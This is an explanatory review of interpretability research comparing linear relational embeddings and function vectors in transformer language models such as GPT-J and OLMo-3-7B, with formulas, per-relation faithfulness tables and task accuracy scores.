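# Linear relation decoding as a predictor of which tasks function vectors capture

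## The question and the terms it needs

Language models can complete many facts that share one form, such as "the capital of France is Paris" and "the capital of Italy is Rome." Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside neural networks, has examined how a model gets from the first item of such a pair to the second. Two related findings were published in 2023. The first is that for some kinds of fact, including capitals, a simple formula of multiplication and addition comes close to reproducing the model's step from the first item to the second. The second is that a single vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, can make a model give capitals when nothing in the prompt asks for one. Neither finding holds for every kind of fact. Whether they hold for the same kinds is an open question, because no published study appears to have correlated the two directly.

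### From France to Paris inside a transformer

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) write a fact as a triple, in which a relation (capital city) links a subject (France) to an object (Paris). The object is the answer the model should give. The relation stays fixed while the subject varies. Relations can also hold between words, as when past tense links "close" to "closed" and antonym links "big" to "small".

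Take the prompt "The capital of France is". A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model that researchers in both lines have tested, has 28 of them. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

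$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at "is" can receive information from the state at "France", but not the reverse. An MLP is a small network that processes each token's state separately, and earlier studies locate much of a model's factual knowledge there. Because attention heads and MLPs only add to the hidden state, a researcher can add her own vector at some layer and let the later layers process the sum.

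After the last layer, a decoder turns the final token's state into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability. Because the decoder produces one token at a time, experiments in both lines of research check only the first token of the answer, which for "Washington" may be just "Wash".

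Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how facts travel along this route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They describe three steps. Early MLPs add attributes associated with the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the prompt's last token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's state and carry it to the prompt's last token.

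Their main evidence came from cutting connections between tokens. When they stopped the last token from receiving anything from the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation first and about the subject second. The experiments show where this information moves, but not what kind of function turns the state at "France" into a state that decodes to "Paris".

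### In-context learning, affine maps and rank correlation

A prompt can also convey a relation through examples, without naming it. Given "Italy, Rome; Japan, Tokyo; France," a capable model infers the task and continues with "Paris." This is called in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, so whatever it infers about the task exists only in its hidden states while it processes the prompt.

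An affine map is a function that multiplies and then adds a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one: multiply by 1.8, add 32. For vectors, a matrix $W$ takes the place of the 1.8 and a constant vector $b$ the place of the 32:

$$R(\mathbf{s}) = W\mathbf{s} + b$$

If $\mathbf{s}$ is the hidden state for France, $R(\mathbf{s})$ should be close to the state that decodes to Paris, and the same $W$ and $b$ should also map Italy to Rome. A simpler approach omits the matrix and adds the same offset to every country's vector. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) calls the first approach multiplicative and the second additive. Country to capital is a standard example of the additive approach, from work on word vectors a decade earlier. Hernandez and colleagues also tried using only an offset, which reproduced the model's answers much less well than the full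 affine map.

Comparing two scores across many relations takes one more tool. To compute Spearman's rank correlation, one replaces each score by its rank and measures how far the two orders agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (exactly reversed). With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between item $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

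Suppose two scores rank four relations in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. The ranks of those two relations each differ by 1, the other ranks match, and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Ranks suit this problem because the scores come from different experiments, so 60% on one has no fixed equivalent on the other.

Hernandez and colleagues ranked relations in three models by how well an affine map fits them. GPT-J's ranking correlated with GPT-2 XL's at 0.85 and with LLaMA-13B's at 0.71, but the GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B rankings correlated at only 0.58. If rankings by the same score vary this much between models, a correlation of 0.6 between two different scores would already be a strong result.

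### Two lines of research, two scores

In the first line of work, Hernandez and colleagues estimated an affine map, called a linear relational embedding (LRE), for each of 47 relations from the model's derivatives at a few example subjects. An LRE's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it gives the same first answer token as the full model. In GPT-J, faithfulness was 88% for country to capital and 7% for person to father. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% and 7.5% for the same relations.

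The second line of research began with Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, averaged the outputs of a few influential attention heads over many such prompts, and summed the averages into one function vector, or FV, for that task. Then they added the vector to a hidden state in new prompts and measured how often the model answered correctly. This rate is called zero-shot FV accuracy when the new prompt contains only a query, and shuffled-label FV accuracy when it also contains examples with randomly reassigned answers. GPT-J's zero-shot FV accuracy on the country-to-capital task was 83.2%. A related method uses a task vector, which is a whole hidden state that researchers copy from one prompt into another.

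The two lines overlap enough to compare. Both cover GPT-J, and Todd and colleagues drew five of their tasks, such as product to company, from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. Both groups also left out items that the model gets wrong when it has a full prompt, so a low score in either line does not simply mean that the model lacks the facts. (Rohweder and colleagues score every subject against whatever the model answers, right or wrong, which makes their faithfulness a slightly different quantity.)

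The question is whether, among the relations a model answers correctly, those with high LRE faithfulness also tend to have high FV accuracy.

It is easy to suppose that the answer must be yes, since both findings amount to something simple doing the work of something complicated. But the simple thing is not the same in the two cases. Write $F(\mathbf{s}, c)$ for the model's final state when the subject's hidden state is $\mathbf{s}$ and the rest of the prompt is $c$. To fit an LRE, researchers hold the prompt fixed at some $c_r$ that expresses the relation, and test whether the answer varies with the subject in an affine way:

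$$F(\mathbf{s}, c_r) \approx W_r\mathbf{s} + b_r$$

To test an FV, they take the examples away, leaving a bare prompt $c_0$, and add a constant vector $v_r$ at a middle layer. The test is whether the two versions decode to the same answer:

$$F(\mathbf{s}, c_0 \text{ with } v_r \text{ added}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{same answer as } F(\mathbf{s}, c_r)$$

The second condition does not require $F$ to be affine in $\mathbf{s}$, because the layers above the point of insertion still run in full and can apply any non-linear processing they normally would to France. The vector only has to replace the effect of the examples, but it must be the same vector for every country. The first condition does not require that any single vector could replace the prompt, because fitting an LRE never involves removing the relation. In the old additive idea, adding a constant offset is the whole computation, whereas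 Todd and colleagues argue that adding an FV, also a constant, triggers a computation that later parts of the model carry out.

### Four outcomes and three views

For any one relation there are four possible results.

| | High FV accuracy | Low FV accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **High LRE faithfulness** | Both succeed: one vector can replace the examples, and the answer is close to an affine function of the subject | LRE alone: the answer is close to affine once the prompt expresses the relation, but one vector does not replace the examples |
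| **Low LRE faithfulness** | FV alone: one vector can replace the examples, but no affine map reproduces the step from subject to answer | Neither: both approximations fail, though the model answers correctly from a full prompt |

Country to capital in GPT-J belongs in the top left cell, with an LRE faithfulness of 0.88 and a zero-shot FV accuracy of 83.2%, although the two groups used different lists of countries (24 against 197). Past tense looks like a case where only the LRE works, since faithfulness is 0.95 and zero-shot FV accuracy is only 19.7%. Company to chief executive has a faithfulness of 0.06, which puts it in the bottom row, but its column is unknown because Todd and colleagues have no such task. No natural cutoffs separate the cells, and a faithfulness of 0.55, for example, is neither a success nor a failure. This is a reason to compare whole rankings instead of counting relations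 per cell.

Three views predict different patterns. On what may be called the shared-structure view, most relations should fall in the top left or bottom right. On this view, a model holds some relations in a compact, reusable form, which makes both approximations work. Some researchers treat function vectors as representations of relations. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026), for instance, describes how to build a vector for an unfamiliar relation as a weighted sum of vectors for familiar ones and use it to complete analogies.

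The separate-steps view starts from the route that Geva and colleagues traced. It treats conveying which relation the prompt calls for and extracting the answer from the subject as separate steps. FV accuracy mainly reflects the first step and faithfulness the second, so a relation could be easy at one step and hard at the other. If this view is right, a good number of relations should fall in the off-diagonal cells, and past tense would not be unusual.

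On the common-cause view, the two scores might well correlate, but this would not show that the two methods detect the same structure. Both scores might be higher when facts of that kind occur more often in the training text or have fewer possible answers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) is the main source for the role of training frequency. It also warns that faithfulness can be high merely because a model predicts the same token very often. For example, an LRE that always gives "University" will have high faithfulness if the model nearly always predicts "University".

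### What a correlation would be good for

It is still unsettled when a single vector can carry a task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that tests of function vectors have concentrated on tasks that are easy to infer from examples and have one-token answers. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the vector from a prompt with several examples is close to a sum of one vector per example, with the caveat that the tasks were toy mappings. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four models, intervening at one token position never transferred the task, although a probe could identify the task from the hidden states every time. Intervening at several positions together, about 30% of the way up the network, transferred it in 96% of cases. Someone who wants to steer a model with a single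 vector would therefore want to know in advance which tasks this will work for.

There is some precedent for using linearity to predict model behavior in this way. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about invented people, companies and places, which the models should have declined to answer. Across 15 relations, the better an affine map fitted a relation, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest using linearity to decide where a model needs stricter checks before it answers, but acknowledge that they have shown a correlation and not a mechanism.

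It is less clear whether an LRE would save work for function vectors. Choosing the attention heads is laborious, but Todd and colleagues do it only once per model. After that, a new task needs about a hundred prompts to average and a test set. Fitting an LRE takes only eight examples, but it also requires computing derivatives and searching over layers, so trying the function vector may be just as quick.

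Rohweder and colleagues propose a better candidate. They take a readout of what a model associates with each subject under the neutral prompt "{} is known for", then check how high the model's own answer ranks in it. Estimating the readout requires no examples of the relation, though scoring it requires the model's answers. Across 28 relations, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74.

Even if the readout predicts faithfulness and faithfulness predicts FV accuracy, the readout may not predict FV accuracy. If faithfulness and FV accuracy correlated at 0.6, the correlation between the readout and FV accuracy could lie anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.98.

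## How linear relation decoding is measured, and which relations pass

According to *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023), Paccanaro and Hinton introduced linear relational embeddings in 2001. They represented every concept as a vector and every relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the matrix should give the object's vector. Hernandez and colleagues kept the name but looked for this structure in language models trained to predict text, rather than training a network to have it. They also allowed a constant vector, which makes the map affine.

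### Estimating the map from derivatives

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis" and the expected answer is "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues read one hidden state, $\mathbf{s}$, at the last token of the subject after some early or middle layer. They read another, $\mathbf{o}$, at the last token of the prompt after the final layer, and the decoder turns $\mathbf{o}$ into the answer. The function $F$ introduced earlier is the model's computation between these two states, so $\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s}, c)$.

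$F$ runs through many non-linear layers, so it is not affine overall. But a smooth function is nearly straight close to any given point, just as a curve stays close to its tangent. The slope of a tangent is a single number. For $F$ the equivalent is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$th number in $\mathbf{o}$ changes as the $j$th number in $\mathbf{s}$ changes. Writing $J_0$ for the Jacobian at one example subject $\mathbf{s}_0$,

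$$F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0, c) + J_0(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0) = J_0\mathbf{s} + \big(F(\mathbf{s}_0, c) - J_0\mathbf{s}_0\big)$$

which is a matrix times $\mathbf{s}$, plus a constant.

Calculus promises a good fit only near $\mathbf{s}_0$, and the tangent at Miles Davis could be useless for Elton John. If the relation really is close to affine, though, the tangents at different musicians should be much alike, and averaging them should remove some of the noise. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight example subjects:

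$$W_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad\qquad b_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(\mathbf{s}_i, c_i) - J_i\mathbf{s}_i\big)$$

The prompt for each of the eight begins with the other seven as worked examples, which makes the model more likely to give the answer that fits the relation instead of another plausible next word. LREs, like function vectors, therefore come from prompts that involve in-context learning, but LRE prompts usually also state the relation in words.

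The choice of examples matters less than the choice of layer. For most relations, the scores level off after about five examples. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that examples the model gets wrong work as well for fitting the map as examples it gets right. Hernandez and colleagues searched for the best layer for each relation. In GPT-J, the chosen layers range from the initial token embedding to layer 11 of 28, with layer 3 for country to capital and layer 11 for past tense.

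### Why the matrix needs scaling

The averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes when the input changes. A transformer applies layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size before the state is used, so making a state larger or smaller has little effect on later computation. Hernandez and colleagues point out that a Jacobian can therefore give the right direction for a change but the wrong size.

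They measured the error by adding up the true derivatives along the straight line from one subject's state to another's, which gives the model's actual change in output. This change was about 2.5 times what $W_r$ predicted for athlete to sport, and 4.2 times for country to capital. They therefore multiply the matrix by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1, and the full formula for an LRE is

$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W_r\mathbf{s} + b_r$$

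Rohweder and colleagues call the constant $b_r$ the anchor and $\beta W_r\mathbf{s}$ the subject term. The anchor is the same for every subject of a relation, so only the subject term can make the output for France differ from the output for Italy. If the subject term is too small relative to the anchor, the map returns much the same object for every subject.

In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.17 across relations at $\beta = 0$, where only the anchor remains. It rose to 0.43 without scaling ($\beta = 1$) and 0.59 at $\beta = 2.25$, then fell to 0.52 at $\beta = 5$. Hernandez and colleagues used 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J because at that value faithfulness agreed best with the causal test described below.

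Using one $\beta$ for all relations may lower the scores of some. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* fits a separate $\beta$ for each relation for this reason, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* found that 7 worked best on a different dataset. Rohweder and colleagues also choose $\beta$ by relation and describe this as the original protocol, but Hernandez and colleagues used one value per model.

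### Faithfulness and the causal test

Hernandez and colleagues measure faithfulness on subjects that they did not use for fitting. With $D$ for the decoder and $t$ for a token in the vocabulary, the LRE succeeds on a subject if

$$\arg\max_t D(\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(\mathbf{s}, c))_t$$

This test gives no credit for ranking the right token second, but it is lenient in checking only the first token of the object. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* gives the example of "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights", which the test cannot tell apart. In most of the relations, nearly every object has its own first token, but the 968 fathers in the dataset have only 400 distinct first tokens, and the 69 universities have 37.

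*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as accuracy in predicting the correct object, whereas Hernandez and colleagues define it as agreement with the model's prediction. The difference hardly matters for the 2023 results, because they test only on facts that the model gets right.

High faithfulness does not prove that the model uses the linear structure. An answer might be readable from the subject's state by an affine map while the model gets it in some other way. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a causal test, which runs the map in reverse. Suppose the model should answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. They take the output state $\mathbf{o}'$ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and solve for the change to Miles Davis's state that should produce it:

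$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W_r^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

The anchor cancels out of this formula because both outputs contain it. $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions in which $W_r$ has a strong effect, because a full inverse would magnify the noise in the others. They add $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to the subject's state, run the remaining layers, and count a success if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. The success rate is the relation's causality score.

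As an upper limit, they replaced Miles Davis's state with Cat Stevens's. In the relations they plotted, the LRE edit did about as well as this replacement at every layer. Writing the output state $\mathbf{o}'$ directly into the subject's position gave different results, which suggests that the LRE edit does more than insert the answer there.

Causality is nearly always higher than faithfulness, averaging 0.81 in GPT-J against 0.59. For country to currency, the two scores are 0.98 and 0.58. A likely reason is that the edit only requires $W_r$ to push the state in roughly the right direction, since the model's own layers then do the decoding. Across relations, the two scores correlated at 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose settings to maximize causality, and at 0.74 when they chose settings to maximize faithfulness.

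Causality resembles FV accuracy more closely in one respect, since both tests add a vector to a hidden state and then run the rest of the model. But the causal edit changes only the subject, while a function vector supplies the relation.

### Which relations pass in GPT-J

Of the 47 relations, 26 are factual, 8 are commonsense (such as fruit to color), 6 are linguistic and 7 reflect social biases (such as occupation to gender). The test uses only the subject–object pairs that GPT-J gets right, about 5,500 of roughly 11,000. Each score is an average over 24 trials with different sets of eight examples. The largest relation, person to mother, has 994 pairs, while a few of the smallest have 19.

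The GPT-J scores below come from Hernandez and colleagues. The last column gives Rohweder and colleagues' 2026 scores for OLMo-3-7B, on which they tested only relations whose subjects are named entities.

| Relation | Distinct objects | GPT-J faithfulness | GPT-J causality | OLMo-3-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
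| Adjective to superlative | 79 | 0.93 | 0.99 | – |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Country to language | 14 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Name to gender | 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 | – |
| Person to native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
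| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Landmark to continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Person to occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product to company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
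| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeds 0.60 for 22 of the 46 relations with published scores, and it varies widely by kind of relation. The linguistic relations average 0.78, with the comparative, superlative and past tense all above 0.90. The factual relations average 0.48. Those about countries mostly score high, while those about companies and people's parents score low. The bias relations have the highest average, 0.83, but several have only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time.

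The relation between a company and its chief executive is the clearest failure. GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies in the dataset, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness. Using other layers and other sets of examples did not help. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear process for these facts. That inference depends on the estimator. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) report that Jacobian estimates miss linear structure in other relations.

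Most of the lowest-scoring relations have names of people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for a model to encode them linearly at a single layer. The number of distinct objects cannot be the whole explanation, because the superlative relation has 79 for 80 adjectives and scores 0.93, while product to company has only 30 and scores 0.31. Rohweder and colleagues favor an explanation based on salience, or how readily a subject brings the answer to mind.

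The wording of the prompt has little effect. Faithfulness ranged from 0.84 to 0.87 across four wordings for capital, 0.78 to 0.81 across three for sport, 0.41 to 0.46 across three for occupation, and 0.92 to 0.93 across two for the superlative. The choice of the eight examples matters more. For product to company, the standard deviation across trials was 0.14, twice that for capitals. The order of relations in the middle of the table is therefore not very reliable, and a gap as small as the one between instrument (0.59) and currency (0.58) is not meaningful.

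### What the matrix and the anchor each contribute

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with several simpler methods:

- The identity method skips the map and decodes the subject's state directly.
- The translation method is the additive approach, $\mathbf{s} + \text{mean}(\mathbf{o}_i - \mathbf{s}_i)$, with a constant but no matrix.
- A linear regression learns to predict $\mathbf{o}$ from $\mathbf{s}$ using the same number of examples.
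- A version of the LRE starts from the subject's raw token embedding, before any layer has processed it.

The full LRE was the most faithful in all four categories of relation. Raw embeddings did poorly, which fits the account by Geva and colleagues that early layers first have to add facts about the subject to its state. The regression used as many examples as the full LRE but did worse, presumably because eight pairs of states only weakly constrain a matrix with millions of entries, whereas each Jacobian describes how the model responds to changes in every direction.

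*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* separates the two parts of the map more precisely. It tests the method on GPT-J with an adapted set of word-pair analogies, 50 pairs for each relation. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, the full LRE reached 95% faithfulness and the matrix without the anchor reached 90%. On the other relations, which concern meanings and encyclopedic facts, the full LRE reached 61% and the matrix alone 40%. Methods that only add a constant reproduced the word-form relations poorly.

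The matrix and the constant matter to different degrees in different relations. For plurals, the map relies almost entirely on the matrix, which also handles irregular forms such as "child" and "children". For the color of things, in tests of Llama-7B in several languages, the matrix alone scored 19%, adding only the constant scored 45%, and the full map scored 70%. Two relations can therefore have similar faithfulness scores but depend differently on the matrix and the constant.

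### Subject states without a relation in the prompt

In "Miles Davis plays the", the words that express the relation come after the subject, so they cannot influence its state, but the seven worked examples that come before the subject can. An LRE may therefore work only because the examples have already prepared the subject's state for a question about instruments.

Hernandez and colleagues tested this by extracting subject states from prompts that contained only the subject and applying LREs fitted in the usual way, and faithfulness was similar. $W_r$ and $b_r$ therefore supply the relation, so the subject's state does not need to contain it. This helps the comparison with function vectors because a zero-shot query also gives the model no information about the relation while it processes the subject.

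Hernandez and colleagues also tried prompts that kept the examples but dropped the words for the relation, as in "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". With those words included, the sport relation was linearly decodable from about layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness collapsed, but without them it did not collapse. They suggest that the state at the subject's last token holds information about the subject and, in later layers, is also used to predict the next word. When the next word is "plays", the model may overwrite the information about the sport, but there is no such conflict when the next word is the sport itself.

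### How far the scores carry over to other models

The three models in the 2023 study are old, and even among them the ordering of relations was only partly consistent, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.85. The highest and lowest scores seem the most stable, since the capital relation scores high and the father relation scores close to zero in both GPT-J and the newer OLMo-3-7B.

Across the 28 relations that both studies cover, the scores for GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B have a rank correlation of about 0.78 (calculated directly from the rounded published figures). Some relations scored very differently on the two models. City to country scored 0.44 on GPT-J and 0.89 on OLMo-3-7B, landmark to country 0.36 and 0.80, and name to gender 0.80 and 0.53. The studies used different values of $\beta$ and different test facts, which may explain part of these differences.

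The OLMo figures should also be discounted somewhat, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects that they scored. They also scored every subject in a relation, including the eight used as worked examples and the eight used to estimate the map. For capitals, these make up 16 of the 24 countries. The score of 0.92 for landmark to continent is weak evidence of linearity because 74% of the answers in that dataset are Antarctica.

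First-token scoring also inflated the scores of the two relations whose answers are years. They initially scored 1.00, but only because OLMo's tokenizer puts a space token before a number, and both the model and the LRE predicted that space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores dropped to 0.74 and 0.79.

The LRE scored much lower on a harder test of the capital relation. Rohweder and colleagues assembled 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and whose capital OLMo names correctly, and used one fixed layer and one fixed $\beta$. The LRE reproduced 12 of the 22 capitals. It got 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text. It typically erred by returning the country's own name or a famous city, such as Geneva for Switzerland. The high score for capitals may therefore be partly due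 to testing a short list of familiar countries.

Lu and colleagues fitted maps by regression instead of using Jacobians, in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted each map on about three quarters of a relation's pairs and tested it on the rest, so no map was scored on the subjects used to fit it. Average faithfulness over 28 relations was between 0.53 and 0.56, close to the 0.59 that Hernandez and colleagues found for GPT-J with a different estimator and a wider set of relations. Always giving the model's most frequent answer for the relation would have scored about 0.20. Changing the type of regression barely changed the order of the relations, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher in every model.

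## How function vectors are extracted, and which tasks pass

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler vector than their final one. They ran GPT-J on many prompts of example antonym pairs and averaged the layer 12 hidden states at the last token. When they added this average to the hidden state of a prompt containing only a new word, the model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore carries some information about the task, but it also includes everything else the model represents at that position. To isolate the task information, they turned to individual attention heads, because the model has to infer the task from the examples and only attention moves information between tokens.

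### Choosing the attention heads

Each prompt consists of ten question-and-answer pairs and a final question, with no description of the task. For capitals, a question is just the name of a country and an answer is just the name of a city. Todd and colleagues keep only the prompts that the model completes correctly. For each task $t$ they take 100 such prompts, $P_t$, and average the output of every attention head at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average is

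$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The examples and the query change from prompt to prompt, so anything specific to France or Italy should largely cancel out, leaving what the prompts have in common.

The next step is to find out which heads matter. Todd and colleagues spoil a prompt by shuffling its answers, as in "Italy, Tokyo; Japan, Rome; France," and run the model on it. Then they run it again with one change, replacing the output of a single head with that head's average from the correct prompts. If $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ on the spoiled prompt $\tilde{p}$, the head's causal indirect effect is

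$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect is 0.05. To get a head's average indirect effect (AIE) in GPT-J, they average over 18 tasks with 25 spoiled prompts each. With $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ for the $i$th spoiled prompt of task $t$,

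$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{18 \times 25}\sum_{t=1}^{18}\sum_{i=1}^{25} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})$$

GPT-J performs all 18 tasks better with ten examples than it would by always giving the most common answer.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and even the most influential one raises the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average. The top heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top ten heads, a set written $\mathcal{A}$:

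$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues stopped at ten heads because accuracy on most tasks had leveled off by then, though it kept improving on a few tasks with more heads. They used more heads for larger models, up to 100 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The method uses the same ten heads for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks such as capitals and antonyms. This reduces computation and keeps the scores comparable, but a task that depends on other heads will get a weaker vector. The risk seems moderate, since the influential heads are fairly consistent across tasks. The vectors also work for kinds of tasks that were not used to choose the heads, such as picking the fruit out of a list of animals.

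To use the vector, one adds it to the hidden state at the prompt's last token, about a third of the way through the model. In GPT-J this is layer 9 of 28:

$$h_9' = h_9 + v_t$$

The layer is the same for every task, so a low FV accuracy may be partly due to a layer that does not suit the task. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted LREs, they searched for the best layer for each relation.

### Zero-shot and shuffled-label tests

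A zero-shot query such as "France" doesn't indicate that GPT-J should output a capital. A shuffled-label prompt puts ten examples with mismatched labels before the query. Both tests exclude queries that the model gets wrong with ten correct examples, so a score can be read as the share of the model's ability that the vector restores. Including those queries changed the results very little.

Across six representative tasks, the vector raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and its shuffled-label accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, reached nearly the same accuracies with the vector (57.1% and 90.7%). Llama 2 70B's zero-shot accuracy rose much more, from 8.2% to 83.8%, and its shuffled-label accuracy reached 96.5%.

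The shuffled-label test is less demanding than the zero-shot test, although the gains in GPT-J are almost the same size, at about 52 percentage points each. Shuffled examples still indicate that the answer should be a city, and the model can sometimes infer the task despite the wrong answers. The average hidden state from the first experiment brought accuracy to 79.5% with shuffled labels but only 9.5% in the zero-shot test. Zero-shot accuracy is more useful for ranking tasks because a weak vector can pass the shuffled-label test, where scores also bunch together near the top.

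The vector also raises accuracy on prompts with a different layout. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other formats in GPT-J, such as "input" and "output" in place of "Q" and "A". Zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, although the results varied a good deal between formats.

### Scores by task in GPT-J

Zero-shot results vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The table also includes results from a more natural test. Todd and colleagues put the query word into an ordinary sentence, such as "When I think of x, I usually", and added the vector at every token the model generated. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared within the first five tokens, or ten for capitals. The averages over sentences are calculated from the published scores.

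| Task | Zero-shot FV accuracy | Average in natural sentences | Range across sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 66.5% | 57–72% |
| Capitalize a word | 70.5% | 86.8% | 76–98% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 56.5% | 46–68% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 69.8% | 36–83% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 40.3% | 19–51% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 49.1% | 16–67% |

(The six zero-shot scores average 52.2%, not the 57.5% that Todd and colleagues report for the same six tasks elsewhere in their paper, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs. A gap of a few points between two tasks should not count for much.)

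Capitals score highest and past tense lowest in the zero-shot column, but the past-tense score depends on how the vector is tested. In natural sentences, the same vector produced the past tense 67% of the time after one wording and 16% after another. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer, instead of adding the sum at one layer. This made no difference for most tasks, but it improved past tense. So GPT-J has a usable vector for the past tense, but it works poorly when added at layer 9 of a bare query.

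The function vector for capitals may score high partly because it makes capital cities in general more likely. When a function vector is passed straight to the decoder, the top tokens are often typical answers. The vector for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for past tense gives verbs such as "received". Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that decode to the same top 100 tokens as the originals but otherwise need not resemble them. The substitute for capitals still scored 58.1%, with wide variation between runs, and the one for plurals scored 23.3%. The substitutes for the other four tasks scored under 6%, so making typical answers more likely does not help much with antonyms or translation.

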